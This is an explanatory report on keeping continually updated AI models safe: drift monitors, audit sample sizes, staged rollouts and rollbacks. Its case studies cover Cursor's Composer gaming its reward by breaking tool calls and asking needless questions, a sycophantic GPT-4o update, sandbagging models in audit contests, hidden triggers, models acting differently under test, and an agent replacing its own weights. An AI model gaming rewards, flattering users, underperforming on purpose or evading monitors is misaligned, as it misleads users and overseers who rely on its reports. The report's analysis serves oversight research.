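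A merge could also make the problem that Zhao's group found much harder to reverse. If the core learned from thousands of notes about finishing tasks, deleting the notes afterwards would no longer restore its earlier caution. A company that had kept the old core and the notes could redo the merge from that core without the suspect notes, but this would require another training run and another evaluation. The company would first have to find out which combination of harmless notes had caused the problem, because no single note in those experiments was suspect.

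## How well tests detect that a model has moved from its vetted version

Zhao's agents became less safe while their weights stayed the same, so comparing weights would not have detected the change. Engineers can also look for drift in a model's outputs, activations, or behaviour under a safety audit, though the checks that take less effort reveal less about harm.

Comparing weights takes almost no compute, because a program only has to subtract one file from another and add up the differences. But the rank-one experiments suggest that the total is a poor guide to how much the change matters.

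Output comparison measures the KL divergence between the updated model and the vetted checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts. In the version that needs the least compute, both models read the same text without generating replies. This check misses changes on other prompts, does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, and can overlook a change in the reasons for an answer. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons than before.

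Comparing activations requires access to the model's internals and a way to interpret the difference. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), training can rotate the direction in which a model represents a feature, so a feature that looks new may be an old one represented differently.

In a behavioural audit, people or other models question the system and judge its answers. Audits come closest to measuring harm, but they are slow and can fail. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes two auditing contests. In one, teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases in a reward model, and some failed even after tens of researcher-hours. In the other, two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

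### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to monitor a model's character traits. Given a description of a trait in ordinary words, a program prompts the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and records the activations each time. The vector is the difference between the two averages, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. To track drift, engineers run the vetted and updated models on the same neutral prompts and measure how far the average activation has moved along the vector:

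$$\Delta s=(\bar h_{\text{updated}}-\bar h_{\text{vetted}})\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Suppose a model has only two activations and the direction for flattery is (0.6, 0.8). An update that shifts the average activations by (3, 4) moves them 5 units along that direction. An update that shifts them by (4, −3) moves them the same total distance but not along the flattery direction at all, so a test that measures only distance can't tell the two updates apart.

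According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen's group showed that these vectors can be used to predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes. *Concept Influence* (2026) adds that the vectors can also be used to identify training data that will give a model a particular persona. A live service could therefore use them to screen a batch of feedback before training on it.

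The vectors are only useful for tracking if their directions keep corresponding to the same traits as the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in pretraining still steered the same traits in the finished chat model, after far more training than a single live update involves. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure can't extract some traits, and it leaves open whether its map of a model's traits holds after fine-tuning.

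### Four kinds of signal on the same models

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, compared persona vectors with other signals for predicting misalignment. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights on narrow datasets and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. GPT-4o judged how often each checkpoint gave misaligned answers, and the researchers labelled those with a rate above 6% dangerous. For each signal, they trained a program on checkpoints from four datasets to predict the misalignment rate, then tested it on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from three other datasets.

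Their own method uses seven directions instead of one: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Once the program is trained, each check only requires running 115 neutral prompts and reading the activations.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
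| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the weight change, one total | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The total change in the weights, which a simple form of parameter anchoring limits, missed half the dangerous checkpoints. The persona vector missed few but raised many false alarms. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the advantage of the trait directions came from both which traits they measured and how many there were.

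The direction in which a model moves matters because harmless training also moves it. In a separate test, the researchers trained the models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In two of the four models, the sensible answers moved the traits 65% and 72% as far as the dangerous ones did. Misalignment rates were 7.4% to 26.4% after training on the dangerous answers and at most 0.5% after training on the sensible ones.

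Nghiem's group did not include the KL divergence of outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how it compares with the other measures. The results also depend heavily on calibration. A monitor calibrated on adapters missed about a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints when the researchers trained all the weights. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint without recalibration and 16.4% of them with it. It also failed on models that were misaligned when training began, and recalibrating didn't fix this. This is a serious limitation for a service that re-anchors, because the new reference may already contain a flaw that the monitor was supposed to find. The researchers list reinforcement learning, which services like CodeBot use, as an open question.

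### Traces that training leaves behind

Persona vectors require engineers to name the traits in advance, while other methods are designed to find what a model has learned without engineers knowing what to look for.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares 33 narrowly trained models with the versions they came from. The researchers ran each pair on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and also added them to the trained model's activations while it wrote. With the averages added, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to unrelated requests with tips about high-growth stocks.

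A GPT-5 agent that had these clues and could ask each pair of models five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but had no clues. The traces were weaker when the training was less narrow. When the training data was mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the training, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Live feedback covers many topics, so it probably leaves weaker traces than most of the 33 models had.

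Kocher and colleagues got better results using only the models' outputs. Their program compares the raw scores that the two models give to every possible next token in a collection of web text. At each position it lists the tokens whose scores rose most, then counts which tokens appear on the most lists. A model trained on cake recipes, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. The result is a list of words that a reviewer can interpret, unlike a KL divergence. It was more informative than activation differences at every tested ratio of unrelated text to training data, including two to one. On models with planted biases, the program found words related to more than a third of the biases. The choice of text still matters, because with a multilingual collection the program found biases that depended on the user's language, which it had missed with English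 web text.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, suggest that many earlier results on reading activations were too optimistic. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted their seven training methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but some methods still made the quirk much easier to find from activations than others. It was by far the hardest to find when one model had learned it from another's answers. Otherwise, it was often hardest when the researchers had mixed it into a model's ordinary training data. Two updates that change behaviour by the same amount can therefore leave very different traces in activations, and an update from mixed live feedback is closer to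 the kind that was hard to detect.

Reusing the tools would avoid retraining them for each update. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a program that describes activation differences in plain language. When trained on the original model, it also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model, performing noticeably worse only on the largest one. The paper leaves updates with broad or unknown aims to future work.

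### How many samples an audit needs

An audit that finds no bad replies doesn't prove that a model never gives them. If a model gives a bad reply with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent replies are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or higher at 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough to reduce this chance to 5%:

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{p}.$$

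Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean replies for each checkpoint. A service that updates every five hours produces 4.8 checkpoints a day, so it would need about 144,000 clean replies a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 14 million a day.

The smaller figure, 144,000 replies a day, is practical when replies are short. At 500 tokens each, they total 72 million tokens, not counting the work of judging them. Testing an agent that spends an hour on each task would be much harder, because 144,000 such tasks a day would occupy 6,000 copies of the model around the clock.

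The judge also makes mistakes. Szablewski and colleagues found that ordinary models, which had never learned the quirks, appeared to show them 0.02% of the time, which they attributed to flaws in the test prompts and the judging model. At that rate, 30,000 replies from a harmless model would include about six apparent failures, and somebody would have to read each one. If one proved genuine, the company would need about 47,000 replies in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

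The replies must also be independent. Replies to the same prompt are often similar, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* bases its statistics on the number of prompt groups instead of the number of replies. A company that draws 100 replies to each of 300 prompts has tested only 300 situations, even though it has 30,000 replies.

One way to reduce the amount of testing is to pool results from several checkpoints. If a company tests 3,000 replies from each of ten successive checkpoints and finds no bad ones, it can rule out a rate of bad replies that stayed at 1 in 10,000 or higher throughout. This takes 14,400 replies a day, but slow drift can go undetected for about two days, and a brief rise at one checkpoint may never be detected.

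Engineers can also calculate the probability of a particular bad reply without waiting for the model to write it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compared the probability of a misaligned answer with that of an aligned one. After a single training step, this measure predicted fairly well how far it would move over the next 375 steps (correlations of 0.77 to 0.80). But ordinary chat data moved it further towards misaligned answers than insecure code did, so a rise would be weak evidence of harm. The method also covers only the wording that engineers thought to write down.

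A third method, which Aranguri and McGrath proposed in 2025, exaggerates the update. As the updated model writes, a program adds extra copies of the difference between its token scores and the vetted model's to its own scores. Suppose an update raises the chance of complying with a malware request from one in a million to 1 in 10,000, and a single token decides between complying and refusing. The log-odds of complying (the logarithm of the odds) then rise from −13.8 to −9.2. Adding the difference of 4.6 twice more brings them to zero, so the model complies half the time and an auditor would see it within a few tries. Kocher and colleagues point out that too much exaggeration makes the text incoherent. The method also won't reveal bad behaviour that the vetted model already had, because there is no difference to exaggerate.

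### Testing where a model is heading

All these checks examine a model that has already changed. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should study how a learning system changes over time. They consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every step, especially if it learns separately from each user.

One proposal is to build sandboxes in which a copy of the system goes through long series of interactions before release. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the system's replies, or let the system choose its own next task. At intervals, the sandbox would switch learning off and run ordinary tests of abilities and behaviour. The records would then be used to train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts the system's later behaviour from its current state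 and upcoming inputs. If the forecasts became unreliable or predicted unfamiliar behaviour, a circuit-breaker would pause learning or roll it back.

Sandbox tests also need many samples. By the same formula, ruling out a 1% chance that a month of learning ends badly takes about 300 simulated months with no bad ending. At one update every five hours, that is about 43,200 updates, and the result applies only to users like the simulated ones.

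Pacchiardi and colleagues raise two doubts about their own proposal. The first is that a learning model might be chaotic like the weather, with tiny differences in starting conditions growing exponentially. If a difference between two copies of CodeBot doubled every ten updates, it would be about a thousand times larger after 100 updates, or about three weeks. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely would then extend a reliable forecast by only ten updates, about two days.

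The other doubt is that a system may settle into any of several end states, called attractors. The loop in which successful pushback makes CodeBot more compliant could lead to one. If pushback fails, users may give up, and CodeBot stays cautious. A sandbox whose simulated users give up easily would show only the cautious outcome. Evaluators can prove that a second end state exists by finding one path to it, but to prove that there is no second state, they would have to show that every path leads to the first. An attacker could also look for paths the sandbox missed.

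They consider both problems avoidable and recommend update rules that bring different versions back together over time. In theory, a KL penalty with a fixed anchor does this, because ideal training on unchanged rewards gives the same result at every update. But rewards change when users react to the model, so the anchor alone doesn't remove the feedback that could create separate end states.

Practical work on the proposal has barely begun. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) scores individual changes to agents' written skills, but it validates the method on only 63 skills and one trait (seeking out data). It does not yet combine the scores into a risk estimate for a whole agent, which it leaves to future work. Since small changes add up, *Layered Mutability* (2026) recommends regularly comparing an agent with a baseline profile and raising an alert when the total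 deviation grows too large.

### Models that recognise tests, and tests that leak

The sampling formula assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it recognises a test and acts more cautiously, even a million clean replies reveal little about ordinary conversations. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring through a one-way channel, so that the agent never sees the findings and can't learn from them that it is being watched. This doesn't help if the prompts themselves look like a test.

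Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which takes few resources and checks whether a model's behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. Her example is a self-driving car, which should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change. Engineers could apply this to CodeBot by sending it the same malware requests in formal test language and in the style of a hurried customer. A gap in refusal rates would suggest that CodeBot treats tests differently from customer requests. Chan notes that nobody has yet tried such tests on models that keep learning, and that they wouldn't be sufficient alone.

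Behaviour that depends on a rare cue is harder to find. If a cue appears in one conversation in 100,000 and CodeBot always writes malware when it does, a random sample of 30,000 conversations has a 74% chance of not containing the cue. Examining the model's internals may help, because training on the cue could shift activations even on unrelated text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies Minder's method to such hidden triggers and looks at every layer instead of only the middle one. However, Szablewski's results suggest that a trigger learned within a varied training mixture could be much harder to detect. Nghiem and colleagues do not claim that their monitor would catch a deliberately hidden trigger.

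Tests can also become part of what the model learns. If evaluators send their prompts through the live service, the system may record their reactions as feedback and train on them. Running the tests on a separate copy with learning switched off prevents this, but the tests can still influence the model if engineers use the results to choose which version to deploy. Suppose a harmful update has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and engineers respond to each failure by retraining with a new random seed. If the harm comes from the data, every version will contain it, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions will pass. Counting the failed attempts and reserving some prompts for a single use would help guard against such lucky passes.

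### When to run the full evaluation again

A company that can't fully evaluate every update needs a threshold on one of the measures that take less work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that monitoring the internal features behind refusals would give early warning, because they might weaken before behaviour changes. So far the evidence for this is weak. In the 24 dangerous runs that Nghiem's group tested, the monitor flagged a problem before the misalignment rate passed 6% in four of them, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and later in four. It was an easy way to decide when to run an audit, but it rarely gave advance notice.

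The 6% threshold is also high, at 600 times the rate in the sampling example. Nghiem and colleagues chose it because it worked well on their calibration runs. They validated the monitor against a judge's scores for the same checkpoint, not against later outcomes for users.

Nobody appears to have validated a threshold on any of these measures against later harm. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) says that turning signals of drift into triggers for re-evaluation and rules for rollback is still "the unsolved problem". Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose treating this as a statistical problem, in which a company states the property it wants the system to keep and continually estimates the risk that the system violates it.

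False alarms limit how sensitive a trigger can be. With 4.8 updates a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 2% of safe updates raises a false alarm about every ten days, while one that wrongly flags 25.5% does so more than once a day. If one update in a hundred were harmful, only about a third of even the better monitor's alarms would be genuine.

A company without a validated threshold can set one based on how much harm it is willing to tolerate. For KL divergence, it can take the limit from the table of caps on rare events, as long as it measures whole replies against the vetted checkpoint on prompts where the event could occur. For trait scores, it can base limits on how far past updates moved them when full evaluations found nothing wrong. Re-evaluating the model at fixed intervals would also be sensible, because all these measures can miss a change.

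Validating a threshold against real harm would be slow. A service that updates every five hours and has one serious incident a year would collect about 1,750 readings in that year but only one harmful case, far too few to set a threshold. Companies could pool their records. Researchers could also let models drift on purpose in sandboxes, but that would validate the threshold only against simulated harm.

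## What products that update their models often have shown

Two companies have published accounts of model updates that went wrong with real customers. Cursor, whose coding agent can receive new weights every five hours, described two ways its model had learned to avoid bad scores. OpenAI described an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and explained why its tests hadn't stopped the release.

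### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's first feature trained on live feedback was Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains the method with a simplified reward. The reward is 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects one, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. Tab therefore does best by showing nothing when *p* is below 25%.

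Cursor's Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and deploying a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain came from showing fewer bad suggestions, which was Cursor's goal.

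Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer, so Jackson and colleagues train on real users as well. Each round has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, and its software records how users respond.
2. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the responses into rewards.
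3. A training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights.
4. Engineers run the new checkpoint through evaluation suites, including the company's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, they deploy the checkpoint, and the next round collects data from it.

The short cycle keeps the data "on-policy", meaning the model in training is the one that produced the data. Older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

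In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said each live step has to be "very large" because the method is inefficient. He may have meant large batches of data, since Jackson's team also reports needing those to get a clear signal from noisy feedback. In a simulation, engineers can compare 16 or 128 of the model's attempts at the same task, but a real user supplies only one. Cassano also said Cursor was trying to shorten the interval between updates, but would have to lengthen it again as Composer took on longer tasks. The interval therefore depends on how quickly feedback arrives, not on how long a safety review takes.

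Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which serves different versions to different groups of users at the same time. The changes were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are modest improvements on measures that customers care about. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or any margin of error.

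They also give no limit on divergence from any earlier checkpoint and describe no rollback procedure. The safeguard they do describe is the gate in step 4, which they present as a check that the new version isn't worse than the previous one. As with a moving anchor, losses too small for the suites to detect could add up over many updates. Jackson's team doesn't mention any safety tests among the suites. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain describes the company's evaluations as a mix of offline and online tests meant to stay close to what developers actually do. Such tests are a sensible way to measure usefulness, but a less honest model could pass them if its code still worked.

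### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer acts on a user's computer through tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

For example, if success scores 1 and failure scores −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average. A broken call is discarded, so it has no effect on training and in practice scores zero. With these scores, breaking the call is the better choice whenever failure is more likely than success. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem.

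In the second, subtler evasion, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking another question was always to Composer's advantage. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

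Jackson's team argues that cheating is more likely in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each attempted cheat becomes "a bug report". This seems right for failures that users recognise, but a polite question doesn't look like a failure, and Jackson says monitoring exposed the pattern.

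Asking questions instead of making risky edits could even have raised the headline measure, the share of edits that users keep. In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 80 are easy and 20 are risky, and users keep 90% of the edits on easy requests and 50% on risky ones. If Composer edits every time, users keep 82% of its edits. If it asks a question on every risky request instead, they keep 90%, but that amounts to 72 edits instead of 82. Anyone tracking only the survival rate would miss this drop, so the number of edits has to be tracked too.

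A KL budget would have limited these evasions without removing the incentive for them. If the vetted checkpoint broke its tool calls on 1% of tasks, a budget of 0.1 nats for the whole reply, measured from that checkpoint, would cap the rate at about 8%. If it asked a clarifying question on 10% of requests, the same budget would let the rate rise to about 26%. The budget allows a larger increase, in percentage points, for behaviour that is already common, and the second evasion was ordinary behaviour in the wrong amount.

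Cursor's next detailed account of reward hacking, *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), concerned simulated training. It describes tasks in which an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model in training has to write it again. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools built on AI agents.

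Composer 2.5's training includes a KL term, which pushes the weights towards a desired change instead of holding them near a tested checkpoint. Where the model has made a local mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, engineers insert a hint into the conversation and record how the model's probabilities change. Training then pulls the model without the hint towards those new probabilities, so the reference is the current model with better information. The Composer 2.5 report doesn't mention training on live users.

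Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build that November.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in about a year. Each combined many small training changes that engineers had first tested separately. Although OpenAI didn't update the model every few hours, the April 2025 update is relevant to continual learning because one of its changes was a reward computed from live use.

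According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included changes meant to improve how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. OpenAI also thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

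The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI had run several kinds of test before the release:

- Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were working on related problems.
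- In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.
- The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

The company released the update because the measurements were favourable, even though the testers were uneasy. It later called this "the wrong call".

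The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem because it measured user approval, which training had also rewarded. A model that has learned too much from approval will do well on such a test. The expert testers' judgement was vaguer but independent of the reward, and only they noticed anything.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed ChatGPT's system message, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

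The first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. It attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The software developer Simon Willison criticised that post as "relatively thin" but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception, hallucination and personality, block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give expert testing more weight, and release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. Separately, it said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users'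 long-term satisfaction.

These changes, including a test for sycophancy, address the problem that OpenAI found. But the company acknowledges that the next unwanted trait may be one that nobody has written a test for. Its decision to let unease from people outside the reward loop stop a launch is a more general reform because it doesn't depend on having the right test.

### Releasing an update in stages

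OpenAI ran an A/B test, spread the rollout over two days and had an earlier version to restore. These are all parts of staged promotion, but a fuller process usually has four parts.

The first is shadow running, in which the new version receives copies of live requests and writes replies that customers never see, while the current version serves them. Engineers can then compare the two versions' replies, or measure the new version's KL divergence from the vetted checkpoint on this week's real prompts instead of a saved collection. Shadow running doesn't expose customers to the new version, so it can't show how they would react to it. It also works badly for agents. When the shadow copy chooses a different command from the live one, engineers must block the command or simulate its result, and after that the two copies are no longer working on the same problem.

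Next, the company sends the new version a small share of the traffic, perhaps 1%, and increases the share in steps. Cursor tested its router, which chooses among several models for each request, in a similar order. It eliminated weak candidates with tests on held-out data, then used live traffic to measure how satisfied users were and what each turn actually cost. Cursor said it needed live traffic because offline analysis can't fully capture how a system behaves in production. Cassano, drawing on Composer's training, added that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently there.

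A release to a small share of traffic needs a stop rule, which sets in advance the result that will halt it. Suppose a service with a million conversations a day sends 1% of them to a new version. The current version produces some kind of harmful reply in one conversation in 10,000, and the new one in one in 1,000. After a day, the new version's 10,000 conversations should contain about ten harmful replies, compared with one if the rate had not changed. A rule that halts the release at five harmful replies would stop the new version 97% of the time and a version with the current rate 0.4% of the time.

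With updates every five hours, each version gets only about 2,100 test conversations before the next one is ready. A rule that halts a version after two harmful replies would then stop the bad version only 62% of the time. It would also halt a harmless version about once every eleven days. Both calculations assume that a person or program recognises every harmful reply.

More traffic doesn't help if the stop rule uses the wrong measure. A rule based on users' ratings might have sped up the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o. A stop rule should therefore include at least one measure that training doesn't reward. For Composer, the rate of editing seems to have been such a measure, though engineers had to notice it themselves.

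A company could keep 1% of its users on the vetted checkpoint for several months and compare everyone else with them, rather than testing each new version only against the one before it. Those users would miss the improvements, but the company would have a running measure of how far its service had moved from the vetted checkpoint.

The last part is a saved copy of the last good checkpoint. Storage isn't much of an obstacle. The weights of a model of Composer 2's size take up about a terabyte, so saving every version for a year at 4.8 updates a day would take about 1,750 terabytes. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided computing infrastructure for Composer's training, said in a Sequoia Capital interview that a single step of simulated training leaves many weights unchanged, so a file of the differences might be 20 times smaller than the full weights. If live updates compress equally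 well, a year of them would take about 90 terabytes. He also said that loading new weights into a running server interrupts it for only about 30 seconds.

Frequent updates make it harder to tell which checkpoint was the last good one. OpenAI had one suspect update and an obvious earlier version to return to, and it took about three days to recognise the problem. In that time, a service on a five-hour cycle would have deployed about fourteen versions, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. Engineers would have to work out which version first had the flaw, or return to the vetted checkpoint and lose every improvement since.

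The saved copy also has to be out of reach of the system it protects. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes experiments in which a coding agent with access to its own model's weights and a path to deployment replaced that model, which changed every service that shared it.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring a checkpoint restores the weights but doesn't undo what the faulty version did. Some of the damage is obvious, such as a message an agent sent or a database it deleted. Damage from a coding agent may be harder to see. Composer's edits stay in customers' programs whichever version Cursor is serving. Users will already have removed many of the bad edits they noticed, so the flawed edits that remain are likely to be those that looked fine.

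Text that a model has stored also survives a rollback. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. A restored model may pick up some sycophancy by reading notes that the later, sycophantic version wrote, and the agents in Zhao's experiments became less safe through stored lessons alone. Keeping weight updates in a separate module lets a company remove them exactly, but the notes remain unless the company stores them with the module and deletes both.

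The faulty version's replies can also end up in later models' training data. OpenAI trains its chat models partly on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If a flattering model wrote some of those responses, or helped to choose them, its successors will learn to imitate it. Companies can reduce this risk by labelling every record with the checkpoint that produced it and excluding records from withdrawn versions. Cursor's loop needs fresh data from the current model anyway, so discarding a few hours of it would do relatively little harm. Labels help less once people have copied the text elsewhere, for example into a public code repository that a company later collects for training.

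Users also change, and a rollback doesn't reverse those changes. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. If someone left a job because a flattering model encouraged it, restoring the old version won't undo that. Users' habits can also affect later training. If the imaginary CodeBot's users have learned that pushing back on a refusal works, they will keep doing it after a rollback. The restored model will receive more pushback than the vetted checkpoint did, and its next updates will train it on those conversations.

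A rollback doesn't fix whatever caused the problem. If Cursor restored an earlier Composer and kept training it on the old reward, it would probably learn to ask needless questions again. Cursor changed the reward in both cases, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention restoring an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI restored the old weights and promised to change how it used feedback.

### Habits or goals

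Jackson's team writes that Composer "figured out" that it could escape a negative reward by deliberately breaking a tool call, but ordinary training can produce this behaviour without the model representing the reward or planning to avoid a bad one. A model occasionally breaks a call by accident, and on a hard task this scores better than an honest attempt does on average. The update lowers the probability of whatever earned a negative reward, which raises the probability of everything else, including the broken call. After enough rounds, Composer breaks its calls on hard tasks.

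Alternatively, Composer may have acquired a general tendency to avoid losing points. The two evasions had the same effect by quite different means, which supports this explanation. If Composer had such a tendency, each fix to the reward would lead to another evasion elsewhere, whereas separate habits should disappear once training stopped favouring them. Two examples aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

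To help distinguish a simple habit from the pursuit of a high score, engineers could switch learning off and tell the model in its instructions that broken calls now count as failures. A habit should continue much as before, but a model pursuing a high score would have a reason to change its behaviour at once. The test wouldn't be decisive, because a model with only a habit might also respond to the instruction. Jackson and colleagues report no test of this kind.

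The GPT-4o case gives mixed evidence about whether the update changed the model's goals. The change in behaviour went well beyond compliments, as one would expect if the model had come to seek approval in general. But a new system message quickly reduced much of the harm, which fits a default manner that instructions can override better than it fits a settled goal. OpenAI described only behaviour in conversation. It did not report that the model hid information from users to keep their approval or pursued approval through a long task with tools, which would be stronger evidence of a changed goal.

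Companies' reports of their own failures show that live rewards in a real product can teach unwanted behaviour to a model that passes its tests, and that rewards from users don't reliably correct it. These reports are poor evidence of how often this happens, because a company can report only the failures it has noticed and chosen to publish. They are even weaker evidence about whether a model's goals have changed. If Composer's goals had changed but users had still kept its edits and been satisfied, every figure in Cursor's A/B test could have looked just as good.

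Companies could make these accounts much more informative by publishing how many checkpoints they deployed, how many the gate rejected and how each version performed on tests unrelated to the reward. Giving outside researchers access to the checkpoints would be better still. The researchers could run the trait monitors and output comparisons on the withdrawn GPT-4o and its predecessor to find out whether any of these checks would have flagged the update before it reached 500 million people.

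## Whether review can keep pace with a model that keeps learning

A full safety evaluation takes far longer than updating the model. Jackson and colleagues can release a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours because automated tests do most of the checking. Experts who test a model for dangerous abilities and read its answers may need weeks, and a model that learns from its users keeps changing while they work.

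### Waiting two weeks for a verdict

Suppose a full audit takes two weeks, or 336 hours, and a service releases an updated model every five hours. About 67 newer versions will be released before the first audit finishes. If the company audits one snapshot after another, the latest audited version will always be between 67 and 134 updates behind the current one. Auditing every version would take about 67 teams working in parallel all year, and each verdict would still arrive two weeks after customers had started using that version.

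The company could instead finish each audit before releasing the update. The audits couldn't overlap, because the data for each update come from customers using the previous version, and customers couldn't use that version until it passed its audit. The company could then release only about 26 updates a year instead of about 1,750.

People who think slowing the learning is enough assume that every change passes a full evaluation before it reaches anyone. A slow learner is then like a series of ordinary releases. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so 26 a year would be frequent but within reach of familiar methods.

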